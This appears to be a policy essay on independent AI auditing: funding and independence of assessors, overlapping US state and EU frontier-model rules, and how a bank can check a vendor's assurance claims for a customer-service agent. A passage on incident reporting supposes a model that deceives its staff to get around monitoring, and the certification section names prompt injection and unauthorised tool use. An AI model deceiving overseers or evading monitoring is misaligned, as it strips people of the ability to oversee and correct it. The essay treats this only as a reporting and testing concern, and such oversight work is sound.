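The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers who opted in would pay fees, which would support the auditors and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit to prevent developers from choosing lenient ones, and auditors would not have to please a client to get their next job.

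This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but others would remain. An auditor may hope to sell the developer other services, or its staff may hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The clearinghouse could also have a conflict, because it would both accredit auditors and rely on them to do the work. If only three firms could test for biological risks, it would hesitate to suspend one of them.

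A shortage of auditors would also cause delays. Suppose developers request 24 audits a year, and there are four qualified teams that each need ten weeks per audit. Each team can finish about five a year, so four requests would be left over after the first year, and a new request would wait ten weeks. After two years the wait would be 20 weeks. Developers might then release their models without waiting, or demand shorter audits. Fees can pay for more teams, but training them takes time.

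Assigning a new auditor each time would add to the delay, since an outsider may need weeks to learn how a large developer's systems work. The clearinghouse could instead assign a team to one developer for three years and then rotate it. The auditors would have time to learn the systems, but they might also become friends with the developer's staff and report less freely.

Political pressure is the hardest problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, so neutral technical oversight by the agencies will erode. It proposes that private auditors do the technical work and the government oversee them. This would protect the testing itself better than the decision about who does it, because officials could still help or punish a company by choosing its auditor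 or threatening the auditor's accreditation. The instruction to CAISI to pause its public reports shows that political interference is a real danger.

Congress could reduce the opportunity by requiring the clearinghouse to choose auditors at random from a published list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest. It could also move the work further from government. Brundage and colleagues favour a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with government approving its standards. This body could discipline auditors by withdrawing accreditation, but government would still influence it by approving its standards.

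The opt-in fee lets the developers with most to hide stay out, and a large developer that has joined can put pressure on the assessor by threatening to leave after a harsh report. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits in public procurement. A developer that stayed out would then lose government business.

### An industry fund modelled on TÜV

Koivula and Tlaie would start with the industry instead of Congress. Their model is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum could bring its founding members together and provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors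 would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, by the authors' mid-2025 figures. METR's autumn work at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Even at $500,000 per person-year, $10 million would pay the staff for nearly 40 assessments of that size. A shortage of qualified people would therefore probably limit the number of assessments before a shortage of money did.

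| | Federal clearinghouse | Industry fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Congress | AI companies |
| Who selects assessors | The clearinghouse | The fund |
| Who pays | Developers that opt in | Mainly the largest AI companies, perhaps with donors |
| Who accredits assessors | The clearinghouse | The fund sets entry criteria at first; accreditation bodies follow later |
| Main source of pressure | Politicians, and developers that can leave | The largest contributors |

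The fund could start sooner because it needs no new law, and officials would have less influence over it. But suppose four companies spend $100 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion. They would contribute $50 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, so the largest would supply 45% of the budget. No assessor would depend directly on that company, but all would depend on a fund that could lose nearly half its income if the company left. If companies committed for several years at a time and paid in advance, the fund would have time to find other money.

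The comparison with TÜV also leaves out an incentive that the boiler inspectors had. Their association both inspected and insured boilers, so a missed fault could cost it money. The proposed AI fund would lose nothing directly if its assessor missed a dangerous capability. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer lower premiums to companies with credible assessments, but they acknowledge that AI's potential for global harm makes this difficult. They also want laws that make clear who is liable for damage, which would give developers a financial reason to want an assessor who finds faults.

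## Meeting the rules of several jurisdictions at once

An assessor's report that satisfies one government may not satisfy another. A developer that sells the same model in California, Illinois and the European Union must deal with several authorities, each with its own forms, deadlines and definition of a serious incident. None of the main laws lists tests the model must pass.

### One release in 2027

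Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations, and plans to release it in the United States and Europe in March 2027. These are the main rules it has to consider:

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it covers | Subject of the assessment | Standard | Assessor | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk | The developer's own published framework | The developer; outside assessment optional | 1 January 2026 |
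| New York RAISE Act | Yes | As in California | Catastrophic risk | The developer's own published framework | The developer; outside assessment optional | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | As in California | Catastrophic risk; compliance with the framework and publication duties | The developer's own framework; unnamed auditing standards | The developer, then an independent auditor it hires | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
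| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Systemic risks | State-of-the-art protocols, none named | The developer; the Commission can order its own evaluation | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No, but it is one way to show compliance with the Act | Developers that sign | Systemic risks and security | Risk limits that the developer sets | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Published July 2025 |
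| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Yes | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and of AI in regulated products | Risk management, data, accuracy, security and human oversight | The Act's requirements; European standards when ready | Usually the provider; an approved outside body for some systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
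| White House accord | No | Six companies | Whether safety controls work | Standards the companies set | An outside auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The European duties start first, while the model is still in training. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The three states set their limit ten times higher, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have duties in Europe but none under these state laws. California's legislature acknowledged that this could leave a gap. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it noted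 that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

All three states require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The laws list the same ten topics, so a developer can write one document for all three. That document should meet the standard in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. In New York and Illinois, developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of each state's administrative costs. They must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

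When it releases the model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. One report can again serve three states if the summaries are in the machine-readable format Illinois requires. If the developer has signed the European code of practice, it must also send the Commission's AI Office a much more detailed report, most of which the public won't see. After the release, the developer must also send the state authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

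The penalties differ far more than the paperwork does. New York and Illinois can fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for this developer would be $60 million.

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what customers do with the model. The bank's customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk while it answers questions about fees. If the software company adds a feature that decides who is creditworthy, that feature will probably fall under the rules that start on 2 December 2027. These were due in August 2026, but European legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026. The delay gives companies more time, but they can't prepare fully until the overdue European standards are ready.

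### What the laws leave open

The US state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft bill defines it in much the same way. But the state laws don't specify how likely such an event must be before a developer has to act, or which test the developer should use to find out, so each developer sets its own thresholds.

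Suppose two developers run the same biology test on their models, and both models score 60%. One developer's framework requires extra safeguards at scores of 50% or higher, and the other's at 80% or higher. Only the first developer has to add safeguards, yet both can comply with all three state laws. A stricter framework also carries more legal risk, because New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for following a lax one. Publication offers some protection, because outsiders can compare the two frameworks, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

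The European rules are more demanding but leave similar gaps. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but for many dangerous capabilities, experts have not agreed on such protocols. The code of practice lists the risks that signatories must always examine, including biological weapons and loss of control, and describes suitable kinds of test. Signatories decide how much risk is acceptable and must justify their decision to the AI Office. Before testing, providers of high-risk systems must likewise choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

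The laws also set few requirements for who may assess a model. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires one every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

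The act's definition is better than most, but it doesn't require accreditation or specify whether a large consulting contract with the developer counts as a financial interest. The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none for AI. It also lets the developer choose the auditor.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer met its duties on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. In the biology example, the auditor could find that both developers complied, without judging whether 80% was a sensible threshold. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within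 30 days of receiving it. The state authorities also get a redacted copy, which makes it harder for them to tell whether the redactions hide a problem.

The code of practice expects signatories to use outside evaluators with expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. A signatory does not need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The fullest requirements for independence and competence apply to the bodies that certify some high-risk systems under the AI Act, but most providers of systems for the uses the Act lists as high-risk will assess their own systems.

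Some states are starting to write their own rules for AI assessors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a group that campaigns for AI laws, describes two measures enacted in California in 2026. SB 813, in its final form, calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. If these rules diverge, an auditor might need to register in California to examine a San Francisco developer for a report that Illinois requires.

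### The White House accord

The nearest deadline for an outside audit comes from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed to four layers of controls and audits:

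- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
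- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives the teams' and auditors' reports, and makes sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

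The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

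The auditors therefore have a start date but no deadline. They may also start a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are ready, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could use that month to question a weak draft. If it waits for the final version instead, its report may show that a company met its own standards, but not that those standards were good.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, sees a larger gap in the accord, which does not specify who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' work.

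Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if companies had to hire firms like it. But the criticism is correct, and anyone can check it against the accord. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the work to two weeks and still say it had an external auditor. Desai's remedy deserves more caution, because a rule written around accounting firms could exclude small research groups. She acknowledges that neither technical skill nor auditing experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, which is a good reason to let companies appoint a team from both fields.

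It is still reasonable to start with voluntary audits. The accord should put auditors in place about a year before Illinois requires them, and it applies wherever the companies work. Nobody yet knows how long a good audit of a frontier developer takes or which records auditors need, so a law passed today might specify the wrong details. After a year of audits, legislators could see which auditors missed problems and which companies refused access. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

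Legislators can learn from these audits only if someone outside the companies sees the results. Under the accord the findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the four commitments don't include publication. The task force could ask for short public reports naming the auditor, the scope, the time spent and any access the company refused. These would take little effort to produce and would give Congress and the states information to use when writing laws.

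The state laws may also make some of these promises riskier to break. New York and Illinois prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a signatory announced in February 2027 that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls when no audit had taken place, either state could probably seek a fine. A company that cancelled its audit and said so would not face a fine under these provisions.

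A signatory that wants one audit to serve both the accord and Illinois could probably use the same firm, if that firm met the Illinois rules on competence and financial interests. The audit would have to cover more for Illinois than for the accord, including whether the company published its framework and followed its own thresholds. If the company agrees to the wider scope now, its first compulsory audit in 2028 should bring fewer surprises.

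### Mapping one set of rules to another

States have already reduced the differences between their laws by copying one another. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but in March 2026 it adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Copying California made New York's law easier to comply with but also weakened its penalties.

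Where two sets of rules still differ, a developer can map them by listing each requirement in one set beside its nearest equivalent in the other. Matching titles is not enough, so somebody who understands both texts has to make the map and update it when either text changes. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that standards bodies' vocabularies for risk, controls and evidence overlap only partly, and that translating between them is slow and prone to error. It suggests combining existing terms in one open glossary and inviting the standards bodies to check it.

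Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how each jurisdiction defines one. Suppose the developer discovers in May 2027 that a model in ordinary use has deceived its staff to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days, even if nobody has been hurt. In Europe this might not count as a serious incident, because the AI Act's definition centres on actual harm.

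Now suppose thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and again nobody is hurt. The European code of practice gives a signatory five days to report a serious security breach like this. Under the state laws, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or another listed harm. A developer that used the shortest deadline everywhere but only one jurisdiction's definition would miss one of these two incidents, so a good map would combine the definitions too.

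Mapping lets the developer collect evidence once and use it several times. It doesn't oblige any government to accept the evidence.

### One method and several thresholds

A common international method would remove more of the duplication. Governments would agree on what to measure, which tasks to use, how to elicit the model's abilities and how to grade the answers. The guidance from the international network of government institutes is a start, but it leaves many of these choices to the evaluator. ITU notes that the laboratories running deeper safety tests rarely use compatible protocols.

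Governments can agree on a test method while each decides how much risk to accept. Suppose two countries use the same test of whether a model can plan attacks on water systems, and the model completes 60 of 500 tasks, or 12%. Country A, whose water companies have weak defences, requires extra safeguards for models that score 10% or more. Country B has stronger defences and sets its threshold at 20%. The developer can use one test for both governments and has to add safeguards only in A.

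The shared test has to be precise enough for both A and B. The 95% confidence interval for this result is about 9% to 15%, which is entirely below B's threshold but includes A's. If A required safeguards only when the whole interval was above 10%, the test would need about 1,000 tasks for a score of 12% to trigger them. The method should therefore allow extra tasks when a result falls close to any participant's threshold.

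National risk thresholds can also affect scoring unintentionally. As an example of how different thresholds can affect joint work, ITU mentions tests by Japan and the UK of whether safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Suppose graders must mark each reply "safe" or "unsafe", and a model gives a vague outline of how to make a poison. A grader in a cautious country may mark it unsafe and a grader elsewhere may mark it safe, so the same replies produce two different failure rates. Graders could instead record what each reply contains, such as a refusal, general information or usable instructions. Each government could then decide which of these count as failures.

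Some tests need to stay national. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese, and a hiring tool has to comply with local discrimination law. Countries could share the core test and add their own tests to it, as individual assessors can.

### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition goes further, because it obliges each government to accept results from the other's assessors. Under the usual agreement for products, each side keeps its own rules but lets the other's laboratories test against them. For example, a 1998 agreement between the EU and the US allows American laboratories to test telecommunications equipment against European rules, and vice versa. Under a more ambitious form, each side treats the other's rules as equivalent to its own.

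Either form requires a legal basis, confidence in the other side's accreditation bodies and a way to suspend an assessor that does poor work. The AI Act provides part of the legal basis by allowing assessment bodies from countries with an EU agreement to certify high-risk systems if those bodies meet equivalent requirements. Recognition is harder for general-purpose models because the United States has no binding federal assessment for Europe to recognise. Joint tests by government institutes build trust but don't require any member to accept another's findings.

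American states can't make treaties, but they can accept foreign rules in their own laws. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would treat developers as complying with it if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The EU would not recognize Illinois's rules in return. This arrangement would save developers work, but Illinois would depend on rules it can't change and on a regulator with no duty to protect its residents.

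Mutual recognition can also weaken standards. If three countries accept one another's reports and one of them accredits careless assessors, developers will have their systems assessed there. ITU points out that companies now update models weekly, so an agreement should require each report to identify the exact model version and should let a government ask for a new test after a major change.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

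Congress could replace the American state rules with a single national one. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Pre-emption, as this is called, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so neither the accord nor an executive order can do it alone. The White House's policy framework for AI, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as proposed but not enacted, would pre-empt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would also have overridden state rules for three years.

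Supporters of a national rule have a good argument about catastrophic risk. An epidemic would spread across state borders, and testing the same model separately for 50 states would waste money and scarce expertise. A national rule would also cover developers that avoid strict states. But the states have written most of the binding American rules for frontier developers. If Congress pre-empted those rules in 2027 without requiring audits of its own, the Illinois audits would never begin.

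The effect of overriding state AI laws depends on what federal law puts in their place. Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it, which would protect residents of stricter states but keep some duplication. It could instead set a single national standard, which would be simpler for developers but would prevent states from strengthening it if it proved too weak.

Illinois law sets more careful conditions for deferring to federal rules. A developer can follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois act, but only if the federal rules address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. Their incident reporting and independent audit requirements must also be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York allows a similar substitution, but only for incident reports. The White House accord would not qualify in Illinois today,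 because its four commitments don't include a duty to report incidents to the government and its audit requirement is much vaguer than the state's.

Congress could adopt the same principle and pre-empt each state duty only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. Developers would then avoid doing the same work twice, and residents would not lose protection in the meantime. The developer in the example would still have to satisfy the European Commission, because pre-emption has no effect outside the United States.

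## How a deployer checks an assurance claim

Few of these laws will help the bank judge the customer-service agent it wants to buy, because most of them apply to developers far larger than the software company selling it. The bank also has no testing laboratory, but it can still learn a lot by reading the company's evidence closely, asking for what is missing and running a small trial.

Suppose in January 2027 the company offers the bank version 5 of the agent, released in December. Version 5 answers phone calls as well as text chats and can block lost cards. The sales folder contains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company's management of AI, an AIUC-1 certificate paired with a SOC 2 report, and a score of 96% on a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. In its brochure, the company sums this up as "independently certified safe".

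### What AIUC-1 and SOC 2 cover

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Three domains cover the risks of an agent leaking customers' data, obeying malicious instructions hidden in its input (prompt injection), and inventing answers or using tools without permission. The other three cover harmful output, accountability within the company, and misuse of the agent to harm society, for example through cyberattacks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* suggests the certificate for customer-facing agents and those with access to confidential data, and the bank's agent fits both descriptions.

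Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent with realistic attacks, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The audit firm Sensiba explains that AIUC receives the auditor's report and issues the certificate. One certified agent interviews KPMG's staff by voice to record their expertise. KPMG told CFO Dive that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

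The audit is annual, but AIUC retests the agent every quarter. That is frequent for a certification, though an agent updated weekly will still change about 13 times between retests.

For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service firm's controls over the data it handles. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It doesn't cover the risks specific to AI agents that AIUC-1 addresses, so the two complement each other.

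The AICPA, the American accountants' organization behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC on 19 October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports an expected full launch in early 2027. If the bank's two documents date from before October, they probably come from separate examinations, and the bank should check that they cover the same product.

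### Who profits from AIUC-1

Nat Friedman's investment firm NFDG led a $15 million funding round for AIUC in 2025. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB also took part, Fortune (2025) reported. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) puts the money raised at $40 million. If the bank's agent runs on an Anthropic model, one of Anthropic's founders has a stake in the company that certified the agent. A personal investment is unlikely to change a test result, but the bank should know about it.

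A bigger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps clients fix their agents, tests those agents, issues the certificates and also sells the insurance that certification makes available. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from advising the companies whose AI management they certify. Desai, whose firm Schellman audits against AIUC-1, argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review, an argument that applies to AIUC's own tests.

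Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if certified agents failed. The price and availability of coverage also depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so a safer agent should get better terms.

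How much this reassures the bank depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC sold policies on behalf of a larger insurer, it could earn a commission on each sale while the insurer bore most of the losses. The bank can ask who would bear the losses under its policy.

### Reading the documents

"Independently certified safe" is too vague to check. The bank should ask the company for a sentence that names the assessor, the product, the criteria and the date, such as "In August 2026 this firm found that version 4 of our agent met the requirements of AIUC-1." If the company can't write such a sentence, the bank should give the claim no weight. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that AI assurance lacks clear descriptions of what assessors are evaluating.

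Next, the bank should look up the assessor in the accreditation body's public register and read the scope of its accreditation. Schellman, for example, is accredited by the American body ANAB to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but for AIUC-1 it is an "authorized auditor", a status granted by AIUC. A brochure could truthfully put "ANAB-accredited" beside an AIUC-1 badge and lead readers to think the accreditation covers AIUC-1. The bank should also check whether one firm produced several of the documents, because those would not be independent opinions.

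For the SOC 2 report, the bank can ask the accounting firm about its experience, its peer review results and how it chose samples, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* recommends. The bank should also ask how many examiners the firm has and how many reports it signs each year. If ten examiners each work 230 days a year and the firm signs 1,000 reports, each report gets little more than two days of one examiner's time. A bank with many suppliers can also compare reports from the same firm. Some standard wording is normal, but identical descriptions of different systems suggest that nobody looked closely.

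The bank then has to check whether the audit covered the product it is buying. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. This audit covered version 4, which answered only text chats and could look up accounts but not block cards. The standard has included controls for voice agents since January 2026, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, but the auditor didn't apply them to version 4 because it didn't take calls.

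The bank needs the full SOC 2 report, not only a badge, because exclusions and bad findings are usually deep inside the report. These reports often exclude suppliers, such as the developer of the language model, and list controls that the customer must operate. Suppose the accountant sampled 25 former employees and found that 3 could still log in a week after leaving. The overall opinion might still be favourable, but a former employee could have read customers' chats, so the bank should ask for evidence that the company fixed the problem.

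The bank should also ask for the AIUC-1 findings that fell below "major", because a small fault in an internal interviewing tool could be serious in an agent that handles bank accounts. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the domains on harmful output and misuse, so the bank should find out whether anyone tested the safeguards or only read a policy about them.

Finally, the bank should check the dates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, so the bank needs the result of the latest annual check. The AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, done in August, so the bank has to request the November retest separately. Both came before version 5. The SOC 2 report covers January to June 2026, which leaves a six-month gap.

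After these checks, the folder supports much less than the brochure implies:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a sound system for managing its AI work | Every answer the agent gives |
| AIUC-1 certificate and November retest | Version 4 met the standard's requirements for text chats | Phone calls, card blocking and other changes in version 5 |
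| SOC 2 report | The company's data controls worked from January to June, with the faults listed | The model developer's controls; the agent's behaviour; anything since June |
| Benchmark score of 96% | The agent did well on public tasks under the company's settings | The bank's own enquiries; privacy leaks; whether the model had seen the questions before |

None of this evidence shows that version 5 is bad. The bank could ask AIUC to test version 5 before signing, or start with text chats and leave card blocking switched off. It still wouldn't know whether the agent quotes the bank's fees correctly, because nobody has tested that.

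### What a pass is worth

The bank spends time on the assessor's quality because a pass from a lenient assessor is worth very little. Suppose that 20% of the agents on the market are inadequate, and that every assessor passes 95% of the adequate ones. A strict assessor also passes 30% of the inadequate ones, and a lax assessor passes 80%. For every 1,000 agents, the results are:

| | Strict assessor | Lax assessor |
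|---|---|---|
| Adequate agents that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Inadequate agents that pass | 60 | 160 |
| All passes | 820 | 920 |
| Chance that an agent with a pass is inadequate | 60/820 = 7% | 160/920 = 17% |

Without assessment, the bank would have a 20% chance of buying an inadequate agent. A strict assessor cuts that to 7%, but a lax one cuts it only to 17%. If the bank can't tell which kind issued the certificate, and each assesses half the market, the chance is about 13%. That figure is too low if sellers choose their assessors, since a seller with a weak agent will look for a lax assessor.

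The risk that remains after certification also depends on how common inadequate agents are. If half of all agents were inadequate, 24% of those the strict assessor passed would be inadequate, as would 46% of those the lax one passed. Even a good assessor's certificate may therefore leave a lot of risk for a new kind of product.

The bank's own trial can make up for much of an assessor's leniency. Suppose the trial catches half of the inadequate agents that reach it and wrongly rejects 5% of the adequate ones. Of the agents the lax assessor passed, 80 inadequate and 722 adequate ones would also pass the trial, so 10% of the agents that passed both would be inadequate. With the strict assessor, the share would be 4%. These figures assume that the trial catches faults the assessor missed as easily as any others. A trial that repeated the assessor's questions would help much less, so the bank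 should test what the assessor left out.

### Trying the agent and watching it afterwards

A useful trial needs bank staff more than engineers. They could take 300 real enquiries, including those that led to complaints, and remove the personal details. Marking the replies against the fee schedule at five minutes each would take 25 hours. The sample should include customers who speak little English and older customers who describe problems in a roundabout way. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds AI evaluations, told Fathom that the same product may need quite different tests for different groups of users.

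To check a privacy claim, the bank can connect the agent to invented accounts and have its fraud team impersonate customers. If 300 attempts produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%. If 2,000 fraudsters a year tried the same tricks, about 20 could succeed.

The bank won't be able to catch some faults. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many situations. Outside auditors often have to test the parts separately and judge from those results whether the whole is probably safe. The bank has less to test because it needs to know only how the agent behaves in its own service. It can reduce the testing further by limiting what the agent may do, for example by preventing it from transferring money.

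The results apply only to the version the bank tried, so the contract should deal with later ones. Reasonable terms for this agent would be:

- 30 days' notice before the company changes the language model, the agent's tools or its powers, except for urgent security fixes, which need notice the same day
- a copy of each quarterly retest, and immediate notice if a certificate lapses or its issuer suspends it
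- time for the bank to rerun its own trial before a new version goes live, and the right to keep the old version for 60 days if the new one fails
- access to records of the agent's conversations and actions, so that the bank can investigate complaints

The company can't guarantee the bank 60 days if it rents its language model from a larger developer that retires old versions at short notice. The bank should find this out before signing and plan for staff to take over the agent's work. A small bank may also have too little bargaining power to get these terms, though several banks buying the same agent could ask for them together.

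After launch, staff should mark a random sample of replies every month. Suppose the agent got 2% of fees wrong in the trial and an update doubles that to 4%. In a sample of 200 replies about fees, staff would expect 4 errors before the update and 8 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect 20 and 40, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Rerunning the original 300 enquiries after each update also helps, because different questions can't explain a change in the answers. Somebody at the bank must have the authority to switch the agent off when the error rate rises.

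This is a lot of work for one product, and many uses of AI, such as suggesting meeting times, don't justify it. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG in the US, told CFO Dive that testing should be proportionate to an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact.

### Do buyers use the evidence?

Fathom interviewed companies in several industries that deploy AI. It reports that they had built their safeguards largely from scratch and wanted independent assurance they could point to, but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it had a reason to look for this demand, and its summary doesn't give the number of companies that agreed. Brown, who sells assurance, told Fathom that clients can't tell which firms can do the work. The UK government also found that the quality of AI assurance on the British market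 was unclear, which makes both accounts easier to believe.

A company that asks for assurance so that it has something to "point to" may want protection from blame more than information about the product. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that insist on a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it. If that is typical, having a report affects who wins the contract but its contents don't, which gives sellers a strong reason to choose a lax assessor. Some buyers do read the contents, though, and accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy warned that careful business partners reject template reports.

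In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim and colleagues tested whether a fuller kind of assurance is practical. Their process sets out who is responsible for what during a system's life and gives assessors interview questions for each group involved. Assessors then rate the system against good practice and write a report modelled on those used in accounting. Kim and colleagues tried the process on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources, and they also interviewed experts. They found early evidence that it worked in both organisations and identified problems particular to each system. This is encouraging for the bank, because these are the problems a general certificate is most likely to miss. But two trials can't show how often the process misses a serious fault, and the study didn't test whether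 buyers who read the reports made better choices.

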